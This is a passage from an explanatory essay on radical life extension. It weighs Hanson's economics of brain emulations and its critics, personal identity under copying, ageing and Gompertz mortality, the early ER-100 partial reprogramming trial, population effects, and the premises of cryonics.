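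Schons's cost estimates for human emulation are not quite consistent. Extrapolating from the mouse, he estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, yet he expects the whole emulation to cost tens of billions. The lower figure makes sense only if scanning gets much cheaper, as it might with faster expansion microscopy.

Schons expects AI to speed up some steps a great deal, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process because tissue still has to be fixed, stained and imaged. In 2025 fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation, and no funder had committed anything close to the sums in the table. The dates are better read as estimates of what a well-funded programme might achieve than as predictions.

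They also refer to something less than the uploading Moravec imagined. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, since no single brain is likely to provide enough. It would work like a human brain but without any particular person's memories or personality. Copying a particular person would take longer, and Schons gives no date for it.

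## What emulated people would change

A person who existed as a program could attend two meetings at once or return to a saved version of herself after an accident. Hanson concludes that such people would make economic output double about every month. His conclusion depends on emulations being cheap to run and on AI still being much worse than they are at most jobs, and neither looks likely in 2026.

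### A mind as a file

A copied emulation would start with all of the original's memories and habits, then have experiences of its own. A company could therefore train one engineer and run a thousand copies. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. Such a copy might finish an hour-long task and then retire or end.

An operator could also pause the program for ten years, and the emulation would notice no gap. Saved copies would serve as backups. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time, so a fire in the computer room might erase a few minutes of their memory instead of killing them.

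Faster hardware would let an emulation think faster. Hanson assumes that cost is roughly proportional to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. But slowing down may save less. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that an emulation running at half speed needs about half the computing but just as much memory. If an emulation spends $9 an hour on computing and $1 on memory, slowing to a hundredth of its speed would cut the computing bill to 9 cents but leave the memory bill at $1, so its total cost would fall by 89 percent instead of 99.

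A programmer could change any number in an emulation's file, but it would be harder to know which changes would make somebody calmer without also making them forgetful. Hanson assumes people will understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks. If he is wrong, emulations might soon stop resembling people, and social science based on humans would no longer predict emulations' behavior.

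### Hanson's argument

Hanson's forecast rests on four premises:

1. Emulations arrive before comparable AI. Judging from past progress, Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities by then.
2. Copies are cheap, so anyone with spare hardware can run another worker.
3. Competition pushes wages down towards the cost of the hardware.
4. Factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, so the economy doubles in weeks or months.

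The wage premise is that competition between copies would push wages down toward the cost of running them. Suppose an emulated accountant costs $1 an hour to run and firms pay $10. Somebody can run another copy, offer it for $9 and still make $8. A competitor then offers one for $8, and the price keeps falling until it is close to $1. Hanson estimates that once companies have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Biological people couldn't live on that. He expects them to retire on their investments, but people without investments couldn't do this.

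The growth premise depends on using output to buy more workers. In *Brain emulation economies the next stage of human development* (2015), Hanson argues that firms would then no longer run out of skilled people to operate their new machines.

Robin Hanson based his estimate of how fast an economy of emulated people would grow partly on a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. He combined this with the past jumps in growth from his 1998 paper and estimated that the economy would double every month, making it about 4,000 times larger in a year.

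In the emulation economy Hanson describes, most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 unusually productive people. The copies would typically think a thousand times faster than humans, live in a few dense cities and work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. The era might last a year or two of calendar time, which the emulations would experience as a thousand years or more. Governments could prevent such an economy by restricting copying, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and close surveillance.

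### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, reviewed the book on Econlib and called monthly doubling its "single craziest claim". He expects zoning rules, scarce resources and any tasks that emulations do badly to slow growth, and would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate.

In *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replied that a sceptic could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry. He argued that obstacles delayed both but did not prevent them, and that the first city or country to remove the obstacles to an emulation economy might dominate the world. Caplan answered (Econlib, 2016) that faster growth runs into more bottlenecks. Even if emulations arrive, he thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that the economy would double every month.

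Putting the odds at one in a million is far too confident, given that growth has jumped before. But the printer is poor evidence for a doubling time of one month, because it can't print the computer chips that emulations would run on. Mines, power stations and chip factories would also have to double every month.

Caplan also thinks employers would copy humble workaholics and threaten them with pain, since a program can't quit. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly because they feared execution. Hanson replies that most people in history have not been slaves, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. Caplan objects that this evidence comes from workers who are free to leave.

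Hanson's economic reply is stronger. If an emulation's wages barely cover the cost of its hardware, enslaving it would bring little profit. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless the first people scanned are killed against their will, they must expect good treatment. But a promise made before the scan would not stop a thief from copying the file, and Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft.

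Caplan checked five random pages of the book to see how much of it depends on this dispute. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he judged 80 percent of the predictions on those pages wrong. Hanson read Caplan's notes as finding 63 percent wrong, and attributed half of that to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be literally robot-like. Even on Hanson's count, many of the book's details would change if emulations were docile slaves.

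Biological people's retirement might not last long. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. If 100 generations passed in one human year, the chance over that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Hanson says he offered only a reasonable hope that humans would be safe, with few guarantees. The 39 percent figure assumes that the risk in each generation is independent. The total risk could be much lower if safety depends mainly on laws and institutions that persist across generations.

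### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes a less competitive world in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He borrows many of Hanson's ideas but doubts that a real world of digital people would much resemble the one in Hanson's book. His term "digital people" covers emulations and any other software people who matter morally as humans do.

Karnofsky also expects very fast growth, but he is just as interested in what digital people could learn about themselves. Someone considering meditation could have a copy try it for several years at high speed, then compare that copy with one that had not meditated. Psychologists today have to compare different people and hope their other differences average out.

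Programmers could make hunger, disease and physical violence impossible in a virtual world. The same control would let a server's owner do almost anything to the people on it, and might help copied rulers stay in power indefinitely. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on digital people's rights.

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes a world where the law protects digital people. Each new digital person starts with a prepaid contract for computer time that lasts until at least 100 years after the birth of the biological original. The server's owner can't significantly change a digital person's surroundings without that person's consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to be shut down.

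The prepaid contract would slow the fall in wages that Hanson predicts but might not stop it. Copying a 40-year-old would mean buying 60 years of running time, which at $1 an hour and human speed would cost about $526,000, more than anyone would pay for an afternoon's work. But if copies worked for decades, competition could still push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them. Countries without the rule would also have cheaper labour, which would pressure the others to drop it.

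### What an emulation would cost

Holding a human brain's synapses in memory would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips. Each rents for about $2 an hour in 2026, so one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

It would not be very fast either. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the chips have to exchange results before each new step. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, but the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11. Hanson's typical emulation would run at a thousand times human speed, which leaves a tenth of a microsecond per step. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so the hardware would have to be much more compact. Hanson thinks extra speed adds little to growth, so the price matters more for his argument.

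In the table, an emulation is assumed to run at one to five times human speed and to take three hours of its own time to write a memo.

| | 2026 | Hardware 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of an emulation's own time | $8,000–$40,000 | $8–$40 |
| One hour of a senior professional's time | About $200 | About $200 |
| A 2,000-word memo by an emulation | $24,000–$120,000 | $24–$120 |
| A 2,000-word memo by AI | 3–9 cents | Less than 0.01 cents |

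At 2026 prices, an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as the professional it replaced, so a firm would have no reason to run one, let alone buy hardware for more. The growth that Hanson predicts depends on cheap copies, so it could not start.

If the cost of hardware halved every two years, it would fall a thousandfold in about 20 years, around Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. Law firms could then replace expensive staff with copies. Each copy could at first earn several times its rent, so investors would pay for more hardware.

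But a call-centre worker paid $5 an hour would still be cheaper than an emulation. Hanson expects emulations to take over quickly once their rent is well below what a human needs to survive. Somebody who lives on $3 a day and works ten hours needs to earn 30 cents an hour. Hardware would have to become another 30 to 130 times cheaper just to match that.

Competition from AI would change the result even more. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of AI by the same factor, so the emulation's memo would still cost hundreds of thousands to millions of times as much as the AI's. The gap could be much smaller for other work, since a memo is a short task that suits AI. But if AI could do an hour's work well enough for $1, an employer would have little reason to pay an emulation $8. Competition would push the emulation's wage below the cost of its hardware, so it could not support itself by doing that job.

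Engineers might be able to run emulations with less computing power by leaving out biological detail. Karnofsky cites an estimate that matching what a brain does would take about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a ten-thousandth of the figure for simulating its neurons and synapses. But nobody knows how to leave out that detail while preserving the person being emulated. AI developers can take the same shortcuts without having to preserve a particular person.

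The evidence so far also goes against the premise that emulations will arrive first. In an older survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, 46 percent of participants at AGI conferences picked emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI researchers picked it. Those researchers look right so far, since AI can already write memos for a few cents, while fly emulations can't learn. Karnofsky expects advanced AI to come first and then speed up the research needed for digital people.

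Hanson's point about factories applies to any worker they can make, so growth could still accelerate if AI does the work. But most of his predictions about emulations' marriages, careers and cities would not apply to AI workers without human memories and habits. Emulations might keep only the jobs where a customer wants a particular person, or at least a human mind.

### One scan, two copies

Suppose a scan destroys Maya's brain, and the clinic then starts two emulations of her on separate computers. Both remember her childhood and expect to go home to her husband. Philosophers disagree about whether Maya has survived.

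On a bodily view, a person continues only as long as her body or living organism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls such views brute-physical. On this view, Maya died in the scanner, and the clinic created two new minds that wrongly remember being her. She would have died even if the clinic had started only one emulation.

On a psychological-continuity view, Maya is whoever inherits her memories, beliefs and preferences in the right way. A single emulation could therefore be Maya, unless inheriting them in the right way requires having the same brain. If there were two emulations and both were Maya, they would be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other was awake. Some philosophers avoid this problem by adding a rule that a person survives only if she has exactly one successor. Under that rule, Maya would survive if the clinic started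 one emulation but not if it started two, even though the second would do nothing to the first.

The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this result by denying that identity is what matters. Uzquiano explains in *What Matters in Survival* that Parfit thought people should value the psychological connections that usually accompany identity. Maya is not identical to either emulation, but she has those connections to both, so the scan gives her what matters in ordinary survival. His answer leaves a practical problem, since both emulations have an equal claim to her house and marriage.

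In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading could preserve Maya only if a mind is an abstract object, like a book that can exist in many copies. Most theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular concrete thing, so he thinks they are incompatible with uploading.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, leans towards thinking people could survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. The survey did not ask about uploading, but when asked about a teleporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death.

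Parfit best explains why a second copy should not be fatal. But Maya's case can't show that psychological connections are enough without a living brain, and the bodily view treats both copies consistently. Hanson's economy doesn't depend on whether people survive being copied, since 1,000 volunteers would be enough to start it and their copies could work either way.

If an emulation makes a copy for an hour's work and then deletes it, Parfit's view suggests the loss is much like forgetting that hour, because everything else continues in the original. Hanson expects emulations to see it that way. But if each running copy is a separate person, deleting one without its consent is killing a person.

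### If emulations are conscious

Functionalists think a computer could be conscious if its parts affected one another the way the parts of a brain do, while biological theorists think only living things can be conscious.

Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness were lost, it would either vanish when the surgeons replaced one tiny part or fade while the patient kept insisting that everything seemed normal. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible.

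Long (2022), in *Digital people*, discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that a brain's chemistry may be essential to how it works, in which case a chip could not fully replace a neuron. This is a serious problem for any emulation that leaves out much of the chemistry, because it would not be the perfect duplicate that Chalmers assumes. Asking the emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the matter. Karnofsky points out that his digital copy would insist it was conscious, but a program that accurately reproduced what he says would insist on this whether or not it was conscious.

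An emulation could do the same accounts whether or not it was conscious, so the economic effects do not depend on consciousness. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan doubts that robots can be conscious, which helps explain why he objects that Hanson's book mostly ignores biological humans. He wants to know how happy these humans would be and how many children they would have after becoming rich almost overnight. Hanson replies that the era would be too short for much to happen to them.

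If emulations are conscious and can suffer, threatening one with pain is as serious as threatening a biological person, and researchers testing a faulty early model might hurt it without knowing. Such harm could affect a great many emulations, since Hanson suggests that they might live in communities of about a trillion. If they had even a 10 percent chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious people in one community would be 100 billion, about 12 times the present human population.

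If emulations are not conscious, deleting one does not harm it. But it would also mean that Maya's conscious life ended in the scanner, and her husband might never be able to tell.

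## Biological immortality: ending the rise in death rates with age

A treatment for ageing would leave Maya in the brain she already has, so nobody would need to ask whether she had survived it. But it would have to change how steeply the risk of death climbs during adult life, which medicine has barely affected so far.

### Four different goals

People who talk about curing ageing may have any of these goals in mind:

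- A longer healthy life. A man who would have been frail from 75 stays fit until 84 and still dies at 85.
- Slower ageing. Between 50 and 70, his body changes only as much as it would normally change in ten years.
- Reversed ageing. A treatment at 70 gives him the body of a 50-year-old, and he then ages at the usual speed.
- Biological immortality. His risk of death stops rising.

If he repeated the reversal treatment every 20 years, he would come close to biological immortality, because his risk of death would move between the levels for ages 50 and 70 without rising over the long run.

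The book *How to Live Forever or Die Trying*, quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, describes a stronger condition called medical immortality, in which neither age nor disease can kill anybody.

Some biologists have reported wild animals whose death rates do not rise with age. Xia and Møller advise caution about such reports in *An explanation for negligible senescence in animals*, because researchers who recover only a few of the animals they study will underestimate how much the risk of death rises.

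### How fast the risk rises

In 1825 the British mathematician Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. *The mechanism between mortality, population growth and ageing of the population* gives his law as

R_t = R_0 e^(αt)

- R_t is the death rate at age t.
- R_0 is the initial death rate.
- α (alpha) measures how steeply the rate rises.

The adult death rate doubles about every eight years, which makes α about 0.087. If a woman has a 0.1 percent chance of dying in the year she is 30, she has a 0.2 percent chance at 38, 1.6 percent at 62 and 12.8 percent at 86.

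Because of this doubling, even large medical advances add few years of life. If new treatments halved the death rate at every age, a 62-year-old would have the risk that a 54-year-old has now, but by 70 her risk would be back at 1.6 percent. The treatments would therefore add eight years at most. Eliminating a disease that causes a third of deaths at every age would add less than five.

The table shows what would happen to people who are 30 now, with a starting risk of 0.1 percent a year.

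| Change from age 30 | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| None | 77 |
| All death rates halved | 85 |
| All death rates cut by 90% | 104 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 109 |
| Risk stays at 0.1% | 723 |

Slowing ageing by half would extend life more than preventing nine in ten deaths at every age. Holding the annual risk of death at 0.1 percent would extend it far more than either. People would then live another 1,000 years on average. Half would die within 693 years, but about one in ten would live more than another 2,300, which raises the average.

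Biological immortality doesn't guarantee a long life. If a woman's risk of death stopped rising when she was 78, it would stay at 6.4 percent a year, and half of such women would die within about ten years. To give old people long lives, a treatment would have to lower their risk as well as hold it steady.

Medicine has made much more progress in lowering death rates than in slowing their rise with age. According to *The mechanism between mortality, population growth and ageing of the population*, even substantial falls have had little effect on how steep that rise is.

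### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Suppose a 62-year-old can expect to live another 22 years. Without new treatments, at 63 she could expect about 21 more. If treatments developed that year add another year, she can still expect 22.

The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, defined the same idea in terms of death rates. A person's risk of dying rises as she ages, and falls if medicine lowers the death rate at each age. De Grey puts the rise at about 10 percent per year of age, so the two effects cancel out if death rates at each age fall by about 10 percent a year. If the risk doubles exactly every eight years of age, an annual fall of 8.3 percent is enough.

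The table follows a woman who is 62 today, with death rates at every age falling at different speeds.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Her risk at 62 | At 70 | At 78 | At 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| 8.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

At 8.3 percent she has reached escape velocity, but half of the people like her would still die within 43 years. If progress stopped when she was 86, her risk of death would start doubling every eight years again.

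De Grey wrote that if death rates at all ages fell by 10 percent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The older person would become frail before the treatments were good enough, while the younger would never become frail. But death rates, including those from accidents, would have to keep falling for centuries. If the decline never stopped, the formula implies that about 42 percent of today's 62-year-olds would live forever, so something must eventually limit the decline.

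### The repair argument

De Grey thinks doctors can reach escape velocity by repairing the damage that living does to the body. He divides the damage into seven categories, which include lost cells, harmful mutations and waste that builds up inside and between cells. His argument has four steps:

1. These kinds of damage cause the decline that comes with age.
2. Therapies can remove enough of the damage to extend healthy life by 30 percent, or about 20 years.
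3. In those 20 years, researchers develop better therapies that add another 30 percent.
4. They can keep doing this indefinitely.

The argument is attractive because each therapy only has to keep patients healthy until the next one is ready, so nobody has to cure ageing all at once.

Step 4 is the weakest. If the first generation of therapies added 20 years and each later generation added half as many as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 40 years. Nobody knows what goes wrong in a human body at 150, because the oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. De Grey nonetheless believed that his approach needed no further conceptual breakthroughs.

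The demographer S. Jay Olshansky compares keeping old people alive to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which each mole is a disease. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he says that "the longer people live, the more moles come up". This is a strong objection to treating diseases one at a time, but it applies to de Grey's plan only if the repairs miss some of the damage, which first attempts probably would. De Grey expected researchers to foresee the problems of each newly reached age and fix them in time, though they would have to do so without having seen anyone that old.

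### The evidence from mice

De Grey also proposed a test in mice of a long-lived strain. Researchers would wait until the mice had lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan, then treble the time they had left. Mice that normally live three years would start treatment at two and live to five. He gave this a high chance of success within ten years if it received perhaps $100 million a year. He thought effective human therapies would take at least 25 years and might take 100.

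The best-known mouse results fall short of that test:

- A mouse from Andrzej Bartke's laboratory in Illinois died in 2003, a week before its fifth birthday. It had lacked a working receptor for growth hormone since birth, so it had not received a treatment in middle age.
- Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported in 2025 that the drugs rapamycin and trametinib together extended median lifespan by about 30 percent. They started treatment when the mice were young adults.
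- Rejuvenate Bio, a company in San Diego, gave partial reprogramming genes to mice 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, and the untreated ones about 9.

The last result is often quoted as a 109 percent increase in remaining life. Measured from birth, the treated mice lived only about 7 percent longer, because they were already very old when the experiment began.

It is also unclear how gains in mouse lifespan translate to humans. A drug that extends life by 30 percent would give mice about nine more months and people about 24 more years. But de Grey argues that calorie restriction, and drugs that imitate it, add little more absolute time to the lives of long-lived species than to those of short-lived ones. If he is right, people might also gain only about nine months from such a drug. His own case for much longer lives therefore depends on repair working differently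 from calorie restriction.

*No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) is more hopeful because of results in animals. Calorie restriction, rapamycin and genetic changes postpone many animal diseases at once and extend maximum lifespan, whereas doctors treat human diseases separately. Nobody has yet slowed human ageing, so Calment's record lifespan can't show that doing so would fail to raise the maximum.

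### The first human trial of partial reprogramming

In 2006 the scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its identity and can form a tumour. Partial reprogramming is meant to stop the process early, so that an old nerve cell becomes a younger nerve cell.

Life Biosciences, a Boston company that the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair cofounded, is testing this in people with damaged optic nerves. Its treatment, ER-100, uses three of Yamanaka's genes and leaves out c-Myc, which can promote cancer. It targets retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain and do not grow back.

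A doctor injects one eye with modified viruses that carry the three genes and a switch that responds to the antibiotic doxycycline. The patient takes doxycycline for eight weeks to turn the genes on. The patient also takes a steroid to prevent an immune reaction to the viruses.

Life Biosciences (2026) announced in January that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the trial, and reported treating the first participant in June. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), the trial will include up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and 6 with a condition in which poor blood supply suddenly damages the optic nerve.

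The company presented its first results in October, covering three glaucoma patients who had received the lowest dose. The Russian science journalist Лищук (2026), in *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*, reports that none had a serious adverse event in 56 days. Two did better on a test of how well patients detect faint lights across their field of view. At 28 percent or more of the points tested, their sensitivity improved by more than four decibels, so they could detect a light about two-fifths as bright as the faintest they could see before.

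These results are encouraging for three people but weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no untreated comparison group, and patients can get better at a vision test with practice. Day 56 also came at the end of the doxycycline course, so the data do not show whether the improvement lasts once the genes are off. Even with no serious adverse events in three patients, the true rate could be as high as 63 percent. The trial's safety board has recommended tripling the dose, and the Veeva trial record allows for up to five years of follow-up.

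### Why one eye says little about lifespan

Glaucoma can blind people but rarely kills them, so even if ER-100 fully restored a 62-year-old's sight, her chance of dying that year would still be about 1.6 percent. *Life Bio's Trial* (2026), published by the longevity news site Lifespan.io, reports that the FDA does not recognise ageing as a disease and cleared ER-100 only for two eye conditions.

The eye is also an unusually easy place to start. Doctors can inject a small dose that mostly stays in the eye and then measure the effect directly. Ganglion cells do not divide, which lowers the risk of cancer. Treating a whole body would mean reaching many other kinds of cell, including cells in the gut and bone marrow that divide constantly. Too little reprogramming would do nothing, too much could erase a cell's identity, and the right amount might differ between organs.

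A. M. Shorrocks, a cancer cell biologist and co-author of *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, has doubts about striking that balance across all the body's adult cells. The article argues that the body's parts depend on each other so closely that holding back ageing without serious side effects would be extremely difficult.

Life Biosciences plans to treat the liver next and may begin human trials in 2027 or 2028. Success there would show that the method works in more than one organ, but not that it helps people live longer.

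### Demographers and optimists

For most of the twentieth century, average lifespan in developed countries rose by about three years per decade. Olshansky and colleagues checked whether this trend continued between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Scientific American reports that gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expect only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

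Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth. In the leading country for each birth year from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years from one birth year to the next. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods for 23 rich countries, they predict gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, with none of these groups reaching an average of 100.

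The main reason for the slowdown is that so few children now die. In Switzerland, slower improvement under the age of 5 explains 54 percent of it, and slower improvement at all ages under 20 explains 70 percent. Deaths at these ages are already known, so this part of the result does not depend on a forecast.

The forecasts for older ages are less certain. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some underestimated lifespans, in one case by more than two years on average. The researchers therefore doubled the forecast improvement at every age. This raised the average Swiss gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well below the earlier pace.

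Others are far more optimistic. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), expected the most diligent people to reach longevity escape velocity around 2030.

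Amodei called a doubling of life expectancy "on trend" because it had almost doubled in the twentieth century. The comparison is misleading because much of that increase came from preventing child deaths, and few of those deaths remain. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 years would require changing how adults age.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether treatments for ageing itself will arrive in time for people now alive. The demographers' forecasts extend trends from a period that had no such treatments. Olshansky and colleagues said that radical life extension is implausible unless new technologies address ageing. Their data are strong evidence that ordinary medicine won't take most people past 100, but weak evidence against Amodei's view, because he assumes that such technologies will exist.

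A better reason to doubt fast timetables is that the treatments take a long time to test. Suppose researchers give 1,000 people aged 62 a drug that halves the speed of ageing, and give another 1,000 a placebo. The Gompertz law predicts about 85 deaths in the treated group over five years and 95 in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of a treatment that made people biologically eight years younger would be much easier to detect, because only about 49 of the treated group would die. Amodei's timetable is therefore more plausible if researchers can reverse ageing than if they can only slow it.

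A blood test that reliably measured ageing would shorten these trials, but the FDA has not approved a universal one. Kurzweil's date looks far too early. Partial reprogramming had been tested in only a few human eyes by October 2026. Death rates would also have to start falling by about 8 percent a year for his date to be right.

### What would happen to the population

Ending ageing may not overcrowd the world as quickly as people often assume. *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, 2010) projected Sweden's population using the country's 2005 population and birth rates. In the most radical projection, where nobody aged after 60, the population grew by only 22 percent in 100 years, from 9.1 million to 11 million. If some people refused the treatment, the population could shrink.

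This is because Swedish women were having fewer children than the replacement level of 2.1. The table makes the more extreme assumption that nobody ever dies. It starts with a generation of 1 million people and adds up the first ten generations, which would span about 300 years.

| Children per woman | Total after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 1.15 | 2.2 million |
| 1.6 | 3.9 million |
| 2.1 | 10 million |
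| 3 | 80 million |

Fortune (2026) puts 2024 birth rates at 1.15 children per woman in Japan and 1.6 in the United States. At the American rate, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before, and the total never exceeds 4.2 million. By comparison, a stable population with ordinary lifespans has about three generations alive at once. At three children per woman, the population would grow very quickly, but it would also grow quickly with ordinary lifespans.

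These totals assume that people who live for centuries have no more children than people do now. If women stayed fertile and each couple had one extra child every 100 years, births would add 0.5 percent to the population each year. With a death rate of 0.1 percent, the population would double about every 170 years. Today's low birth rates therefore make overcrowding unlikely in the first century, but they don't reliably predict whether it would occur by the fifth century.

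Even ordinary gains in lifespan could slow population decline. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares cutting death rates to Japan's level with immediately raising birth rates to replacement. On current trends, Belarus's population would fall from 9.6 million in 2021 to 8.4 million in 2050. With Japanese death rates it would be 9.5 million in 2050, and with replacement birth rates 9.1 million.

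Ending ageing would also change who works and who needs support. De Grey expected retirement benefits to disappear because nobody would be frail. He worried more about the years before everyone could get the treatment, and thought limiting it to people who could pay would provoke large-scale violence. He also expected people to avoid dangerous but necessary jobs once they believed much longer lives were coming.

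The population would eventually become very old on average, though not necessarily in poor health. *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* uses a simple model in which the risk of death is the same at every age, so the average age depends only on the birth rate. With one birth a year for every 100 people, the average age would settle at 100, and with one for every 200 people, at 200. People might then hold positions of power for centuries.

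## Cryonics: preserving people for a later technology

A treatment for ageing that arrives in 2070 will come too late for somebody who dies in 2030. Cryonics is an attempt to save that person by storing the body, or only the brain, until doctors can repair it. In October 2026 about 740 people were in storage, and nobody has ever revived a person stored this way.

### When a person is dead

Suppose a man's heart stops at ten o'clock. He is clinically dead, because he has no pulse and isn't breathing, but resuscitation might still save him. At half past ten the doctors give up and declare him legally dead, and a cryonics team can start work. Many of the synapses that held his memories may still be there.

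Cryonicists care most about information-theoretic death, which is damage so great that no technology could recover the person's memory and character from what remains. Cremation causes such damage. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) argues that a legally dead patient may not have reached this point, and that survival may come in degrees. For example, a revived patient might recognise his wife but remember nothing of the last ten years.

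Nobody can test whether a person is dead by this definition. A doctor can check for a pulse, but can't look at a damaged brain and rule out every technology that people might ever invent.

### Other uses of extreme cold

| Practice | What people store | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo freezing | A living embryo, a fraction of a millimetre wide | Yes |
| Organ banking | One organ, for a transplant | In rats |
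| Suspended animation | A living person, by a method known to be reversible | Not yet possible for long periods |
| Cryonics | A legally dead person, or only the brain | No |

Nautilus' *Can the brain survive cryonic sleep* mentions an embryo that was stored for 30 years and then carried to term. An embryo is so small that protective chemicals and heat reach all its cells quickly. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices*, from the longevity site Lifespan.io, describes rat kidneys that kept animals alive when transplanted after storage. A kidney only has to filter blood again, but a brain would have to both work again and retain the details of one person's life.

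### The argument for cryonics

The case for cryonics depends on five steps:

1. Memory and character lie in lasting structures in the brain.
2. Preservation keeps those structures.
3. Storage lasts until somebody can revive the patient.
4. Revival becomes possible.
5. Somebody chooses to do it.

If any step fails, the patient does not come back.

### Where memories are

Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. McKenzie and colleagues point out that these patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact, so neither can depend on continuous activity. Short-term memory probably does, so memories of the last few minutes before death would probably be lost.

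That evidence supports the first step but doesn't identify which structures matter. Most researchers suspect the synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman found in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses, though none had settled the question.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. The neuroscientists agreed much less about what this means for preservation. Only 45.6 percent thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory from a complete static picture of a brain, while 32.1 percent thought it impossible.

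Survey respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved with chemicals and then cooled would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 percent, but the estimates clustered around 75 percent and 10 percent. Memory specialists gave a median of 30 percent and other neuroscientists 50 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

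Respondents gave a 40 percent chance that somebody could in theory use such a brain to build an emulation that behaved as if it had the original's memories. The figure rose to 62 percent if researchers had recorded the brain's cell activity before death, which nobody can yet do for a whole human brain.

These numbers warrant caution. Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the others replied, although the invitation didn't mention preservation, so it is unlikely to have attracted mainly enthusiasts. Kendziorra co-founded the cryonics company Tomorrow Bio. The survey also told respondents to assume that the procedure had gone perfectly, which it rarely does.

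### Vitrification

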